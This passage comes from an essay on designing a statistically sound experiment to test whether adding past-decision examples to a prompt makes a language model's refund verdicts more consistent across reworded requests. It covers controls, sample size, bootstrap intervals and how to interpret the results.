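One set of examples can't support a claim about examples in general, so the team should draw at least five sets at random from the manager's past decisions, with two approvals and two denials in each. For each set, the team should also write the matching prose and make the versions without verdicts and with reversed verdicts. It should keep each set fixed while the model judges all the clusters.

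The order of the examples can matter about as much as the choice of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models ten example sets in ten orders each, on classification and reasoning tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.25 percentage points between sets and 1.97 between orders of the same set. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. Most of the models were small, and the study measured accuracy, which could respond differently from disagreement. The team can still account for order with little extra work by giving each set its own random order, so that the measured difference between sets includes order effects.

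The team then measures how often the same message gets different verdicts with two different sets of examples. A shop that plans to use one permanent set would want to know how much its verdicts depend on which set it picks. If the shop plans to search for similar examples each time, the examples would vary between messages, and the disagreement would show up in the verdicts customers receive.

The team should pick the best set of examples using one half of the clusters and report its effect on the other half. If the same data are used for both, the winner's measured effect will tend to be too high. Suppose all five sets are equally good and each measured effect has an independent random error of 0.02. The best of the five will still look about 0.023 better than average. Ordinary intervals don't fully correct for this. In a simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), 95% intervals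 contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the procedure picked a winner from close competitors.

### Finding borderline cases without being misled

If most requests are clear, examples have little disagreement to reduce, so the test needs many borderline cases. One way to find them is to run each candidate request four times under the rule alone and keep those with split verdicts. This also picks up many requests whose verdicts split by chance.

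Suppose the model approves a request 90% of the time. The chance that four runs include both verdicts is

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4 = 0.34$$

About a third of such requests will pass the screening. Among those that pass, two screening runs disagree 52% of the time, while two fresh runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). If the team used the screening runs as its baseline and then added examples that had no effect, disagreement would still appear to fall from 52% to 18%.

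Statisticians call this drift regression to the mean. A case that looks extreme on one measurement is partly extreme by chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The effect can be large. Yao and colleagues took the 65 requests on which DeepSeek had given split verdicts, plus 72 others, and ran them four more times. Only 42 of the 137 got split verdicts, so at least 23 of the 65 that had seemed borderline got the same answer in all four new runs. The study avoided this problem by measuring its effects, including the baseline, on new runs.

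Even with fresh runs, the choice of requests can bias the result. If the team chooses requests that are borderline under the rule alone, almost any change to the prompt may make them less borderline, and the test will miss requests that the examples turn from clear to borderline. The team can instead screen each candidate under the rule alone and under the rule with a spare set of examples, then keep it if repeated runs disagree under either prompt. Tests with irrelevant examples would also show how much disagreement falls when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

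The shop may struggle to find enough borderline requests in its records. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes software that adds complications to a plain request until the model passes about half the time. Similar software could produce borderline refund requests, but it would tailor them closely to one model, and the manager would have to check each one.

About half the clusters should come from a random, unscreened sample of real requests. These show how often an ordinary customer would benefit from examples, while the borderline clusters show whether examples help when there is room for improvement. The two results should go in separate columns, because the mix of clusters is artificial and an average over it would not describe either group.

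### What to measure

The main outcome is the disagreement between wordings of the same request, minus the disagreement between repeat runs of one wording. The team calculates this difference for each cluster under each prompt, then averages over clusters.

A low score on that measure doesn't show whether the model's verdicts are correct, so the team also needs the paired score, which requires the right verdict on both the original request and its decisive-change partner. The team should also report the share of requests that the model approves under each prompt. A fall from 55% to 5% would show, without a statistical test, that the model had started rejecting nearly every request.

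To claim "without loss of accuracy", the team should decide in advance how large a loss it could tolerate, because a small test will often find no significant difference even when there is a real loss. It can then claim success only if the whole interval for the change in accuracy excludes a loss that large. Differences are hard to detect when few verdicts change. Zhou and colleagues had 370 requests, but in a typical comparison only 26 verdicts changed between safe and unsafe. About 78% of those changes had to go in the same direction for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

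Average accuracy can also stay level while many individual verdicts change. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two versions of Llama on 2,000 exam questions, with ten answers to each question. The newer version scored only 1.6 points higher. But after excluding questions that both versions almost always got right or almost always got wrong, Cacioli found that the newer version was reliably better on 34% of the rest and reliably worse on 28%. Comparing only one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes. The shop should therefore count the verdicts that examples correct separately from those they make wrong, and read the requests in the second group.

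### How many clusters?

The team first decides on the smallest effect that would justify adding examples. Suppose wording causes disagreement of 0.12 under the rule alone, and the manager would accept longer prompts if examples reduced it to 0.08. The smallest effect is then 0.04, or four fewer contradictions for every 100 pairs of customers with the same story.

Because the model judges each cluster under both prompts, the team can subtract one result from the other within the cluster. The subtraction removes much of the variation between easy and difficult stories. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 across clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size, which in this case becomes

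$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.20^2}{0.04^2} \approx 196$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.04. So the shop needs about 196 clusters. Halving the effect it wants to detect would quadruple that number.

The formula treats the example set as given. With 200 clusters, the standard error of the average difference is 0.20/√200, or 0.014. If the true effects of different example sets also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then five sets raise it to

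$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{200} + \frac{0.02^2}{5}} = \sqrt{0.00020 + 0.00008} = 0.017$$

That change cuts the power from about 81% to 67%. The team can restore the lost power by adding clusters or sets.

| Example sets | Clusters needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 3 | About 565 |
| 5 | About 322 |
| 10 | About 244 |
| 20 | About 217 |

With a single set, the standard error can't fall below 0.02 however many clusters the team collects, and power never gets much above 50%. Messing found the same problem with a single judge and a single wording, where more data made the estimate converge on the wrong value.

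The 0.02 is only an illustration, close to the spread in accuracy that Li and colleagues found between sets. Giving each set its own order could raise the spread to as much as 0.03, and five sets with 200 clusters would then have only about 54% power.

More runs per wording make the estimate of repeat-run noise more precise. Suppose the model's decision on a request is a coin toss under all six wordings. The estimate for that cluster then has a standard deviation of 0.20 with two runs per wording and 0.08 with four, because four runs give six pairs to compare instead of one. Most requests are less noisy than that, but four runs seems a sensible starting point.

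*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, on a test with 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single answers could distinguish them. Pairing the answers by problem and averaging over many runs lowered the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise because it can increase the effect of wording. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that remains after unlimited repetition. The team should test at the temperature it will use with customers.

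Each prompt takes 6,400 model calls (200 clusters × 8 messages × 4 runs). The rule alone is one prompt, and each of the other five versions needs five sets, so the full experiment has 26 prompts and takes 166,400 calls. It would be cheaper to start with only the rule alone and the rule with examples, which takes 38,400 calls. If disagreement doesn't fall, the controls aren't needed, because there is no improvement to explain. If it does fall, the team should run the examples again alongside the controls, because the first result may have been partly luck and the provider may have changed the model since.

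### Intervals and comparisons

The team can use a bootstrap to put an interval around the average difference. A computer draws 200 clusters at random from the 200 in the test, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The computer must draw whole clusters, with all their wordings and runs, because eight messages about one neighbour aren't eight independent pieces of evidence.

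Counting repeated runs as new evidence is a particularly serious mistake. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that if every run gives the same verdicts, extra runs add no information, but a test that counts each run separately can make a chance difference look arbitrarily certain. Messing found an example in a leaderboard of AI agents, where intervals based only on rerunning the same 89 tasks separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

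A bootstrap is less reliable when it has few units to resample. In Qiu's maths test, 95% intervals from resampling templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. Two hundred clusters are plenty, but five example sets are too few to reliably measure the variation between sets. The team should resample both the sets and the clusters, and also report the result for each set so that readers can see whether one unusual set produced the whole effect.

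Comparing the rule alone with the rule plus examples tests the main claim. To find out why disagreement fell, the team must compare the examples directly with each control. A significant effect for examples and a non-significant one for prose wouldn't show that examples work better, because the two effects could be nearly equal, such as 0.041 and 0.038. With four such comparisons, one may look significant by chance. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests.

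With a standard error of 0.017, the interval extends about 0.033 on either side of the estimated fall. An estimated fall of 0.04 would give an interval from roughly 0.007 to 0.073. The manager could then conclude that examples help, but not that they help enough to be worth adding. If the whole interval lay below 0.04, the manager could conclude that examples weren't worth adding.

It is harder to tell whether the examples reduce accuracy. If changes in accuracy have the same standard error, a shop that measures no change can rule out a loss of 5 points but not one of 2.

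### How to read the results

The table lists the results the shop might get from comparing the rule plus examples with the rule alone, and how it should interpret each one.

| Wording disagreement | Other results | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Accuracy and paired score hold, and no control does as well | The claim holds, and examples do something that prose does not |
| Falls | Prose does as well | The clarification helped, so the shop can put it in the policy and save the cost of examples |
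| Falls | Irrelevant examples do as well | The original prompt was probably unclear about the task or the answer format |
| Falls | Examples without verdicts do as well | The facts of other cases are enough, and the shop needn't risk showing wrong verdicts |
| Falls | Reversed verdicts do as well, and the model's verdicts move away from the manager's | The model follows recorded verdicts, so the benefit depends on the quality of the records |
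| Falls nearly to zero | The model denies almost everyone, and the paired score collapses | The model became consistent by always denying, and the claim fails |
| Falls within each set | Different sets give different verdicts on the same message | One fixed set might help, but searching for new examples each time could make matters worse |
| Falls only in near cases | Partners of near cases get the wrong verdict | The model is copying the most similar example |
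| Stays the same | Repeat-run disagreement falls | Examples make the model less random but no less sensitive to wording |
| Stays the same | The interval excludes a fall of 0.04 | Examples have no effect worth paying for |
| Unclear | The interval includes both zero and 0.04 | The test was too small to decide |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Relevant examples might reduce inconsistency much more than irrelevant examples do, but only slightly more than a prose explanation of the rule does. In that case, most of the benefit comes from clarifying the rule.

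A careless team is most likely to mistake a model that always denies for a success. Suppose examples reduce wording disagreement from 0.12 to 0.01, but the model's approval rate falls to 2% on requests the manager would approve and to zero on requests the manager would deny. Consistency looks almost perfect, and overall accuracy is still about 51% because the manager would deny the original request in half the clusters. But in nearly every cluster, either the original or its partner deserves approval, so the average paired score can't be much above 2%.

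### Other models and other policies

A positive result would apply only to the model and refund policy tested. To repeat the test on another model, the team should keep the same stories and example sets but screen for borderline cases again, because these differ between models. The random clusters need no screening, so they allow a direct comparison between models. The team should report each model's results in a separate row.

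Repeating the test on other policies takes more work, because each one needs its own stories, examples and expert. The policies should differ in how much they leave to judgment, since examples may help a model apply a phrase like "good reason" but not a 14-day limit. A moderation rule against harassment would be a useful third case, because people disagree about what it covers.

The number of policies limits what anyone can conclude about policies in general. Yao and colleagues used a simple test that looks only at each policy's average effect. If examples made no difference, each average would be equally likely to come out positive or negative. With $P$ policies, the chance that they all point the same way is

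$$\frac{2}{2^P}$$

If examples reduce inconsistency on every policy tested, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 6.25% with five policies and about 3.1% with six. The experiment therefore needs at least six policies to meet the usual 5% threshold.

### What a small team could do first

A team of two or three people could start with 30 clusters of eight messages and three example sets. They would test seven prompts: one with the rule alone, three with the rule and examples, and three with the rule and prose. Running every message four times with each prompt takes 6,720 calls. I would keep the prose prompts even in a test this small, because rewriting two sentences of policy is the shop's easiest alternative to adding examples.

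A pilot of this size can't settle the claim, because with the illustrative figures above, it would reliably detect only a fall of about 0.11 or more, nearly all of the original 0.12. It is still better than the ten pairs of paraphrases in Madur's test, and it can expose large failures, such as a model that starts denying everyone. It will also reveal faulty paraphrases and show whether the manager and a colleague agree about the stories.

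The pilot's other purpose is to replace the guesses in the sample-size calculation. If the paired standard deviation comes out at 0.20, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.27, so the main test might need about 125 to 350 clusters, even before allowing for differences between example sets. Planning for the upper part of that range would be prudent. A pilot can also show whether to spend further calls on more stories, more example sets or more runs. In one of Messing's applications, a small sample led to broadly the same allocation as a full study eight times its size.

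The team could use *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, to compute standard errors for clustered data and apply Holm's correction. Its power calculator compares two accuracy rates, so the team would use Miller's formula for the power calculation on disagreement, with the standard deviation from its pilot.

Before paying for the main test, someone should read every cluster in which examples changed the majority verdict. Thirty clusters are few enough to read in an afternoon. The manager may find that the model's new verdict on the neighbour's fall is right for a reason the policy doesn't mention.
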